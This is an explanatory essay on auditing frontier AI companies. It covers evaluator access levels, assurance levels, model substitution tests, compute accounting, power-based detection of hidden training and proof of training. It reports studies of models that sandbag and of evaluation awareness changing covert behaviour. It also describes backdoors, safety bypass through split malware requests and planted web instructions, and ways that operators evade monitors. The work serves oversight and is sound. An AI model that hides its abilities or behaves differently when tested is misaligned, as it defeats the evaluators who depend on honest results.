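Much of the argument for deeper access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Casper later helped write both of the January 2026 schemes. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a model, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose, so they may never try the phrase that triggers a backdoor. As Hurel and colleagues summarise the argument, auditors who lack information about the model's design may also be wrong about why it produced a particular output.

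Che and colleagues (2025) tested the value of deeper access on open models from which researchers had tried to remove harmful capabilities. They compared five input-only attacks with six "model tampering" attacks, which altered the model's weights or activations. The success of the tampering attacks helped predict how well other input attacks would work, and gave a conservative estimate of that risk. Fine-tuning could also undo leading removal methods within 16 training steps. An auditor limited to prompts might have concluded that the capabilities were gone. For a closed model, however, tampering may overstate the immediate danger, because customers usually can't alter its weights.

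The results are less encouraging when a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), one team trained five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models using black-box methods, methods that examined the models' internals, and further training, but could not reliably distinguish them from the honest ones. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This kind of fine-tuning is available from AL2, so the most effective way to recover hidden abilities in this experiment did not require the full white-box access of AL3.

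Newer evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and change its behaviour accordingly. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied this in OpenAI's o3 by editing its chain of thought. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning in a second comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The researchers had to be able to edit the chain of thought as well as read it, and none of the three Access Levels lists the ability to edit it.

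A model may also register that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model stated its awareness in 0.8%. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. An outside evaluator with only black-box access could not have run either experiment.

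Apollo Research concludes that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. The figures are good evidence for a weaker claim, that black-box tests can make a model look safer than it is, but they don't show that such tests are worthless. In the o3 experiments, the model took covert actions at a rate of at least 13% under every condition, so a black-box test could still have revealed the problem while underestimating its size. The experiments were done by developers or in partnership with them, and Apollo, an evaluation organisation, would benefit from the access it recommends. Apollo wrote the post with AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works.

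Apollo's proposed minimum does not match any Access Level. Besides the two AL1 items already mentioned, it includes fine-tuning, which is in AL2, and intermediate activations, which are missing from the AL2 list. Apollo also proposes a rule of access parity, under which outside evaluators should get the equivalent of any access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. For example, a company that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests would have to let outsiders do the same. This rule would adapt to new methods more easily than a fixed list, but it would require little of a company that did little testing, so the minimum would still be necessary.

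### The security objection

Companies have good reason to worry about granting this access. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture and size. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and its weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An honest evaluator with poor security could likewise expose a model that was expensive to develop.

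A company can use the matrix by Hurel and colleagues to see which of these risks a request for access would raise. The printed version splits the six types of access into eight rows and adds a column for weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause real-world harm. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. Medium means the access helps but is not the main mechanism, and low means it contributes little or only indirectly.

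Two of the rows compare as follows:

| Risk | Querying the model | Modifying its internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | Medium |
| Reconstruction of its capabilities | Low | Not applicable |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | High |
| Bypassing its safety controls | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | Medium |
| Stolen login details | Medium | Medium |
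| Access that outlasts the evaluation | Medium | High |

The right-hand column covers the ability to change a model's weights, activations or safety controls, which Hurel and colleagues consider the riskiest type of access. An attacker who gained this ability could plant a backdoor or remove safety controls, so manipulation and safety bypass are rated high. Weaponisation is also rated high because the attacker could later use the backdoor to trigger harmful behaviour. If the company forgot to end the access after an evaluation, the attacker could keep changing the model. Theft is rated medium here but high in the row for read-only access to internals, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them.

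Even ordinary queries get a high rating for safety bypass, so a company can't avoid the problem by refusing everything beyond AL1. The ratings don't measure how likely an evaluator is to carry out or enable an attack. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that many of their real-world examples did not involve evaluators.

Sources disagree about the risk of fine-tuning. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2, which includes it, is unlikely to pose significant security risks. Hurel and colleagues place it in the row of their matrix for modifying a model's internals. The risk depends largely on what the evaluator can change. If the company lets an evaluator fine-tune an isolated copy on its own servers and deletes the copy afterwards, no customer will use the altered model. Letting an evaluator write to the company's main copy would be far more dangerous,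 but the matrix puts both cases in the same row.

Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. Against theft, they suggest secure enclaves (protected hardware that isolates data during processing), environments from which nobody can export files, logs of each session, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. Against safety bypass, they suggest isolated fine-tuning and time-limited access. Login details should expire automatically, and evaluators should use hardware security keys. The developer would be responsible for the technical measures and would share responsibility for most of the others with the evaluators. Their table of safeguards has no entry for manipulation of the model, though this is one of the main dangers of letting evaluators modify it. Isolated fine-tuning would also help against manipulation.

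Companies can adopt many of these measures without new technology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on devices that the company issues and monitors. A company could also divide the work so that no auditor sees everything. In mergers, companies already use "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but take no part in decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Nondisclosure agreements, liability for breaches and professional sanctions would give auditors a strong reason to be careful.

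More technical arrangements could let auditors analyse sensitive material without taking possession of it. The non-profit OpenMined has tested its PySyft software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The tests used secure enclaves on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that secure enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

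Auditors need protection from the company as well. If a company can watch the tests, it may train its next model to pass them. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they won't train on evaluation data. To prevent companies from observing or influencing the tests, Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments. These could conflict with the security measures above, since an auditor on a monitored company laptop has little privacy. The auditor and the company would have to agree in advance on what the company may log. Brundage and colleagues also propose rapid independent mediation for disputes over access. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference.

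## What can the lower levels detect, and what do they take on trust?

An auditor with full AAL-1 or AAL-2 access still sees only part of a company, so any conclusion about the whole company depends on assumptions about the rest. At AAL-1, those assumptions cover most of the company. AAL-2 auditors test more of them but still assume that the company is not trying to deceive them.

### Right about a part, wrong about the company

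Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds of abstraction error, and an honest, competent auditor can make any of them.

Portfolio blindness means auditing only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer usually has many systems, including research models that only its staff use and versions made for particular customers. In June 2025, for example, Anthropic announced Claude models for US national security customers, which Brundage and colleagues cite as an example of systems with fewer guardrails. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude would learn little about the safeguards on the others. Auditors easily make this mistake because they tend to examine the systems that are easiest to test.

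Configuration drift occurs when the system that customers use differs from the one the auditors tested, even if the underlying model is the same. Suppose auditors test a chatbot that cannot browse the web, and the company later switches browsing on. The chatbot can now read pages in which an attacker has hidden instructions, a danger the auditors had no reason to test for. A looser filter or a new system prompt can matter just as much. So can a rule that sends some users' queries to a different model, perhaps only at certain times of day.

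Parts that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse to write malware but agree to write each of its harmless-looking components. An attacker can request the components from several accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious. According to Brundage and colleagues, academics demonstrated this kind of attack before anyone discovered it in real use. An auditor who tested the model's refusals one conversation at a time would miss it. An auditor could also overestimate the risk, because strong controls may keep it low even when the model has dangerous abilities.

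Finally, a company with a well-protected product may still guard its secrets badly. In 2024 US authorities arrested a Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets, and the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had stolen secrets from OpenAI. Tests of the two companies' chatbots would not have revealed either weakness. Thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without the company's filters, and an auditor's favourable findings about those filters then offer little reassurance.

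### Three weeks at AAL-1

Suppose a developer gives auditors three weeks to examine a model just before its release. The auditors query the model through an application programming interface (API), the connection that customers' software uses. They run their own tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking, biology and manipulation, and keep these tests private so that the company can't train the model to pass them. They also do some red-teaming, deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They read the documents the company has supplied and interview key staff about who reports to whom.

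This work can reveal dangers that show up in standard tests, such as a model writing working exploit code (software that takes advantage of a security flaw) or explaining how to make a controlled substance. The auditors may also find that a basic safeguard does not work, or that the company's internal documents plainly contradict its stated policies.

In the sample AAL-1 conclusion that Brundage and colleagues give, the auditors report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" after a three-week evaluation. Like the negative form of limited assurance, this gives only the result of a search, and the worst behaviour the auditors see is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. The words "reliably" and "novel" also leave room for considerable danger, because the conclusion would still hold for a model that helped with a novel attack once in ten attempts,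 or one that made familiar attacks much faster.

The auditors may miss model abilities that only sophisticated methods can bring out. They may also miss gaps between documents and practice, which they are poorly equipped to find. For example, they might read that the safety team must approve every release but not check whether it approved past ones. They are unlikely to find a system or training run that nobody mentions, and Brundage and colleagues do not expect them to catch intentional concealment.

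The conclusion of an AAL-1 audit depends on the company's representations, which auditors mostly accept without checking. They even rely on the company's word that the model they tested is the one customers will get, since Brundage and colleagues introduce a check for this only at AAL-2. If an engineer gave them the wrong version by mistake, the audit could describe a model that no customer ever used.

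AAL-1 rules out only some abstraction errors. For example, the auditors may avoid confusing a test of a model with a test of the complete system, including its filters. Their conclusions about the company's processes apply only to how it used them for the audited system, unless that system is almost all the company works on.

### Months at AAL-2

AAL-2 auditors still use the company's documents to work more efficiently, but they draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather directly. If the company has written a safety case, they verify most or all of it.

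One method available at the lower levels is to repeat a sample of the company's own tests. Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 hacking tasks on average, but its score varies by chance from run to run. A company that ran the test five times and published only the lowest score would typically report about 25. An auditor who repeated the test once might get 30, but a difference of five could easily be chance. Repeating it many times would make the selective reporting easier to spot. The auditor could also find it directly in the test logs, if they recorded five runs where the company had reported one.

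An auditor who repeats a company's test exactly also repeats its weaknesses. If the company used poor prompts, the auditor may get the same low score and wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. AAL-2 auditors therefore do more extensive and targeted red-teaming of their own. They also look for sandbagging, but the experiments described earlier suggest they cannot yet detect it reliably.

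The auditors then compare policy with practice. They read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers. They also ask people in different departments how the company really makes decisions. Suppose the company's rules require a red-team report before each release. If someone has ticked the box for the report on the checklist but nobody can produce it, the auditors have found a possible breach. Interviews may show whether staff lost the report, never wrote it, or regularly tick the box without checking.

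With these methods, auditors can find careless safety work, selective reporting of favourable test results, basic security failures and departures from policy in the areas they examine. In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors report that they reproduced the company's capability evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A release gate is a set of conditions that a model must meet before release. This conclusion covers one deployment, so a reader cannot assume that the company followed the rules for the next. The wording also implies that the auditors repeated all the capability evaluations, but the method Brundage and colleagues describe requires them to repeat only some. A real report should state how many tests the auditors repeated and who chose those tests.

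The conclusion of an AAL-2 audit depends on the sampled areas being representative and the company not actively deceiving the auditors. The auditors could miss undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas they did not sample. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless equate AAL-2 with accountants' "reasonable assurance" in their glossary. This seems generous, since accountants who give reasonable assurance on financial statements must look for fraud.

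### Drawing 20 decisions from 200

A sample can mislead the auditor even when everyone is honest. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a company made 200 release decisions, including those for minor updates, and that 10 of them broke its own rules. An auditor who draws 20 decisions at random will find one breach on average. The auditor will find none if all 10 bad decisions are among the 180 left out of the sample. The probability of this is:

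(180 × 179 × … × 171) / (200 × 199 × … × 191) ≈ 0.34

The auditor therefore has about a 34% chance of missing every breach, which accountants call the detection risk. A sample of 50 would reduce it to about 5%, but the auditor would have to examine two and a half times as many decisions. Rarer breaches are harder to find. If only two decisions had broken the rules, a sample of 20 would miss both about 81% of the time, and one of those decisions might have been to release a dangerous model.

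A clean sample of 20 also doesn't rule out widespread rule-breaking. If 26 of the 200 decisions had broken the rules, an auditor would still have about a 5% chance of drawing none of them.

These figures apply only if the auditor selects the decisions at random. If the company picks the 20, it can leave out all 10 bad ones. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because staff asked for typical decisions may send those with the most complete paperwork. The auditor also needs a complete list to draw from, because a rushed release that nobody recorded cannot appear in the sample.

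An auditor might instead choose the riskiest decisions. This may be a better way to find serious problems, but the share of breaches among those decisions would not be a fair estimate of the share among all 200.

### Matching the deployed model to the audited one

Findings about a model are of little use to customers if the company gives them a different model. AAL-2 auditors check for this by developing a statistical signature, a pattern in the audited model's outputs that they can compare with the deployed model's outputs. They need many answers because the same model can answer the same question differently each time.

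Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that compares two sets of answers. In an audit, it would work as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the audited model (A) and the deployed model (B) and collects several answers from each.
2. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the two models give the same answers with the same probabilities.
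3. The auditor scores how similar the answers to each prompt are, both within each set and between the sets.
4. The auditor combines the scores into a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and rejects the null hypothesis if the result is too large to be a likely effect of chance.

The squared MMD is:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

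Suppose the only prompt is "Name a colour". The audited model answers "blue" 70% of the time and "red" 30%, while the deployed model gives each answer half the time. Two answers score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The average similarity is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 between two answers from the audited model, 0.50 between two from the deployed model, and 0.50 between one from each. The squared MMD is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if the two models were the same.

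Real answers are longer, so the auditor needs a more detailed similarity score. Gao and colleagues found that a simple score worked well. It is related to the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. The auditor has only a limited number of answers, so the measured MMD will rarely be zero even if the models are identical. A standard way to allow for this is to mix the two sets of answers, divide them again at random many times, and calculate the MMD for each division. If the original value is larger than 95% of these, the auditor has good reason to think that the models differ.

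The test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against a range of changes, with an average of 10 samples per prompt. At the median, it would miss a real difference almost a quarter of the time, so an auditor who found no difference would not have proved that the models were the same. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 had different output distributions from the models Meta had released.

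Those differences could come from fine-tuning or from quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce costs, so they don't necessarily mean that the providers were cheating. Gao and colleagues could obtain the original models because Meta had published the weights. An auditor of a closed model, however, depends on the developer for the reference version and needs to confirm that it is the version the auditors tested.

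Sometimes the change is much larger. The hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one large language model (LLM), Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to a different one, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, according to Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*. The company announced the change, but a customer who missed the announcement could have kept requesting the old model by name. Similar problems existed before language models became widespread. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that in 2022 Chen and colleagues reported significant shifts in a third of the other machine-learning services they tested.

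Auditors therefore have to repeat the comparison, but this need not be expensive. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, a negligible sum for an audit that lasts months. The paper's own method uses log-probabilities and can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. These values can vary slightly when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes different numbers of requests together as demand changes, so the auditor has to distinguish this variation from a real change.

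A company could make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some queries to another model. If it diverts a fraction *q* of them, the squared MMD falls to *q*² times its value under full substitution. In the colour example, diverting 10% would reduce it from 0.08 to 0.0008, so the auditor would need far more answers to notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text output were weak against partial substitution and could also miss quantized models. Differences in the software that runs a model can cause false alarms.

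If the company recognises the auditor's queries, it could answer them with the audited model and serve customers a different one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this with prompts that look like ordinary customer queries. The auditor collects one answer to each prompt from the service, scores it, and ranks it among answers from the reference model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. With the newer method in *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor calculates how likely each answer would be under the claimed model, and does not need reference answers to every prompt. For either method to work as intended, the auditor should use an account that the company cannot identify. Even then, the result is not conclusive because other researchers have shown that a provider can fake a model's fingerprint.

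The auditor also can't tell from a changed signature what has changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) lists several possible causes, including a new model, different software, methods that speed up the model, and a new system prompt. The auditor would have to ask the company which of these applied and check its answer. But a company could loosen its filter for questions about pathogens without affecting the answers to ordinary prompts, so the signature would stay the same even though the system had become more dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore claim only that AAL-2 rules out some kinds of configuration drift.

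To guard against the others, they suggest that each certificate state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and which changes would require a new assessment. After such a change, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditors had reviewed the change. The auditors would first have to know about it, and because AAL-2 includes only limited monitoring, they would often depend on the company to tell them.

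### Is AAL-1 enough to be called an audit?

One objection to AAL-1 is that calling such limited work an audit may give false comfort. Bogen (2025) warned in *Assessing AI*, a Center for Democracy & Technology report, that people often use terms such as "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and that these terms risk losing their meaning. Applying "audit" to three weeks of tests and a few interviews could make this worse.

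Brundage and colleagues say that AAL-1 would not meet some standards, such as the general auditing standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. They answer the objection by saying that AAL-1 still improves on self-assessment.

Some evidence supports this reply. When British and American government institutes tested models before release, they found safety problems that the developers then fixed, so outsiders can find problems in time for a company to act. But some of those tests involved deeper access than most outside evaluators get, and not every AAL-1 audit would necessarily find as much.

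Self-assessment is a low standard of comparison, however, and false comfort depends on how much a clean result reassures the reader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain dangerous ability. If the audit would detect the ability half the time and never raised a false alarm, a clean result should reduce that estimate to:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

If the ability were harder to bring out and the audit would detect it one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an accurate report could reassure a reader far too much.

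An unfavourable result can be much stronger evidence than a favourable one. If the auditors get the model to write working exploit code, they have shown that it can, however short the audit was. AAL-1 is therefore better suited to finding dangers than to ruling them out.

Readers may not understand this, and the expectations gap in financial auditing suggests that many will not. The consequences would be worse if a company could gain legal benefits from a superficial audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection from liability in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors, which they think would leave almost everyone worse off.

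The AAL proposal calls for audit reports to state the assurance level, the scope, and anything the auditors excluded, with the reason, including any refusal of access. Someone who sees only the words "independently audited" in an advertisement could still think the audit was more thorough than it was. Calling AAL-1 a review, the term Homewood and colleagues prefer for their own proposal, would reduce that risk without changing what the auditors do.

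## How would the higher levels detect deliberate concealment?

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 look for mistakes and carelessness and would probably miss a model that the company deliberately hid. At AAL-3, the auditors try to catch most concealment. At AAL-4, they want a conclusion that would hold even if a company with ample money and expertise took every opportunity to cheat.

Auditors who allow for the possibility of deception need to know whether their evidence is genuine and complete. Brundage and colleagues consider completeness very difficult to establish, because small acts can have large consequences. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

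| | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Can detect | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs; material misrepresentations; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs; hidden systems without safeguards; selective disclosure |
| Cannot detect | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Evasion techniques unknown to the people who designed the checks; undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography |

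AAL-3 auditors assume that their monitoring works as intended and that at least one of them is honest and competent. If someone corrupted the monitoring system, the auditors could reach a wrong conclusion without noticing. Brundage and colleagues therefore think that a very sceptical party, who expects the company to exploit any chance to deceive, would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

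At AAL-4, several teams with no shared dependencies examine the company separately, so one dishonest or careless team matters less. Other specialists attack the verification tools to find out whether they can be made to give false results. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors will eventually have to rule out deception by AI systems as well as by staff.

### Accounting for computing power

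A frontier training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, so it leaves a large gap in any honest record of how a company used its chips. Compute accounting is the search for such gaps. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the task into four claims that an auditor would have to verify:

1. The company trained its declared models, and generated their outputs, in the way it says.
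2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The declared work accounts for all the computing power in the known data centres.
4. The company has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

A company that wanted to cheat would do so on the claim the auditors were least able to check, so strong evidence for the other three claims cannot make up for weak evidence for that one.

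To check the third claim, the auditor first works out how many operations the company's chips performed in a given period. The company supplies a register of the work it ran, of the kind described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The auditor verifies entries in the register and subtracts the verified work from the total. A hidden training run could be no larger than the unexplained remainder.

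Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a company has 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company uses them at 40% of that speed on average. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they perform:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the auditor cannot explain 3% of this, the gap is 9.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is too small to hide a run of more than 10²⁵ operations in those 90 days. At 5%, the gap is about 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is large enough to hide such a run.

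An ordinary estimating error could use up this margin. If the chips really ran at 42% of their top speed, the auditor would have underestimated the total by 5%. Baker and colleagues list estimating utilisation among the problems researchers still have to solve. Gaps also add up over time. Four consecutive periods with 3% unexplained would leave room for a run of 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations spread over a year, even though each period looked acceptable, so the auditor has to carry the unexplained balance forward. Larger companies also need more precise accounts, because a 3% gap would be ten times as large with a million chips.

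Brundage and colleagues' sample AAL-3 conclusion allows for this. In it, the auditors report that compute accounting confirms "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", but they make no promise about smaller runs. The conclusion also depends on a complete list of the company's chips, since the sum above cannot reveal an undisclosed data centre.

An auditor can sometimes avoid the accounting by showing that a group of chips could not take part in a large training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into small pods with slow connections between them. Chips that train a model together have to exchange gradients constantly, which the slow connections would make impractical. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing the company's code.

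### Measuring what the chips are doing

A dishonest company could falsify its register, so the auditor needs independent evidence of what the chips are doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside the chip that record clock cycles or similar signs of activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already produce. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report that such readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest workloads when someone had disguised them. The auditor also has to trust hardware that the company controls.

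A sensor outside the chip avoids that dependence. In the newest physical test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a probe clamped around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip recorded 23.4 hours of current. A statistical model learned the pattern of current during permitted work, such as answering prompts or sitting idle, and raised an alarm when the current departed from it. The method needs no examples of forbidden work, so the auditor does not have to guess how a company might disguise its training.

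The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The result is impressive, but the scale was very small. The AI model had 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, whereas a frontier run links thousands of them. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who adapts to it.

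The monitor depends on a complete and accurate recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of that recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was later idle. An auditor would notice this at once. Other incomplete or corrupted recordings made the monitor miss hidden training and raise no false alarms to reveal the problem. Auditors can test for this by running some training themselves and checking that the alarm goes off, but at least one kind of corrupted recording passed that check. They would also have to know what the chip was doing when they made the original recording.

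Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. Kimpson and colleagues instead tried to detect training from the power drawn by a whole data centre. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating intensely and exchanging results, which uses less power, so the data centre's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm, typically about once a second. In simulations, a method that followed this rhythm as it sped up and slowed down detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The method needs only two meter readings a second.

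Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. All of this evidence is synthetic, because the team had no measurements from a real facility with many chips.

An alarm would not prove that the company was training a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues can distinguish training from ordinary use of a model, but they acknowledge that any work with a similar rhythm would also trigger their detector. Auditors should treat an alarm as a reason to ask the company what it was running and to check the answer.

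Power readings and compute accounts can strengthen each other, because hiding a training run from the power meter can make it more visible in the accounts. In small-scale training, the most effective concealment required between 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same result. If the same penalty applied to frontier models, a company that wanted the equivalent of an ordinary run of 10²⁵ operations would need at least 1.9 × 10²⁵, which would no longer fit into the 5% gap in the example above.

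### Proof of training

Compute accounts rely on the register entries being true. If a company says it spent a month training a model, an auditor can ask for proof of training, which is evidence that the computation produced that model.

Jia and colleagues formalised one version in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the company regularly saves the model's weights (a checkpoint) and records which data it used between one checkpoint and the next. As *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains, the auditor then loads a checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor accepts the record if

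‖*W*′ − *W*‖ ≤ ε

where *W* is the checkpoint in the company's record, *W*′ is the auditor's own version, and ε is the largest difference the auditor will tolerate. Some tolerance is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

Repeating an entire frontier run would be far too expensive, so the auditor repeats a sample of it. In a small experiment in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 50 of 1,000 stages took 6.1% of the original training time. If a company had falsified 100 of the 1,000 stages, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them only about 0.4% of the time. If it had falsified 10, the sample would miss all of them about 60% of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to detect a largely invented record but can easily miss a small omission.

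A more basic problem is that a false record may take far fewer resources to produce than a real training run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that researchers had repeatedly found such weaknesses, and lists both scale and resistance to forgery as unsolved problems. Researchers had tested later defences against single attacks but not combinations of them.

Repeating the training also requires the auditor to have the company's weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this requirement. It is a cryptographic certificate showing that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information. In principle, a company could prove that it had followed a declared training procedure and keep everything else private. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system needs about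 15 minutes to prove a single training iteration of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 iterations one after another would take almost three years.

Fine-tuning is easier to prove when it changes only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving time per step in its less demanding setting, which comes to roughly 47 hours for 10,000 steps in sequence. A laptop can check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds.

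Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs, not how it was trained. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a digital seal that prevents it from changing them later. The auditor chooses the test material after that, so the company cannot prepare the model for that particular test. The company then proves the model's score on it. In benchmarks of the main operations inside a model, the proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check it in less than half a second.

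This kind of proof could be very useful to an auditor who has to confirm a test result without seeing the weights. But it does not reveal what data the company trained the model on or how much computing power it used, which compute accounting requires. Neither kind of proof can show that the company did not train a second model elsewhere.

### Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation

An ordinary log is weak evidence against a dishonest company, which can edit it before the auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log makes later editing visible. The usual method relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. Almost any change to the data produces a different hash. Each new log entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so altering an old entry means altering every later one too. If the auditor regularly copies the latest hash, even a completely rewritten log will not match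 the auditor's copies.

The hashes show that nobody has changed an entry since its creation, but they can't show that the entry was true to begin with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes reducing this problem by having the auditor capture, hash and timestamp all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The auditor can later ask the company to show that its declared work corresponds to this traffic. The proposal does not cover chips in places the auditor doesn't know about, and it is less mature than power sensing. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed suitable network taps, the devices that would intercept the data, as something for engineers to develop or find among existing products.

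Hardware attestation gives the auditor evidence about the software on a chip. When the chip starts, a protected circuit calculates a hash of the software the chip loads and signs the hash with a secret key stored in the chip. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the auditor can be fairly sure that the chip started with the approved software and can rely more on the activity logs this software produces.

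Some chips already have such features, because they also protect ordinary customers from hackers. Baker and colleagues think built-in features could eventually give auditors the most complete view of what a chip does. But the auditor must trust the manufacturer and everyone who handled the chip, and companies might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. The OpenMined enclave tests used this kind of protected hardware, but only for small systems.

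AAL-4 auditors would look for tampering by taking some chips apart, which destroys them. If 1% of a company's 100,000 chips had been altered, destroying 300 chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only ten chips had been altered, the chance would be about 3%.

### Inspections, bounties and refusals

Some of the most useful checks at AAL-4 need no new technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, compare the count with the company's list, and look for damage to the sensors. Brundage and colleagues list both "short notice" and "unannounced" inspections for this level. Even a day's notice gives a company time to move or switch off a good deal of equipment.

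Whistleblower bounties pay people who report hidden computing power or theft. A large hidden project needs many people, and any of them could report it. If each participant had an independent 5% chance of coming forward, a project with 5 participants would have about a 23% chance of exposure, while one with 100 would have more than 99%. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a company would choose people it trusted, but a bounty makes that trust harder to maintain. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness is uncertain and depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. They expect such programmes to work poorly against small uses of a model, which need only a few people.

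If a company refuses to let auditors see something and has no adequate justification, the auditors draw an adverse inference, meaning they treat the missing evidence as unfavourable to the company. Suppose the auditors ask to enter a data hall and the company refuses, saying the hall holds a customer's military secrets. The auditors may reach the same conclusion without going in if the company offers power readings and sealed network logs instead, but if it offers nothing, they have no basis for assuming that the hall is harmless.

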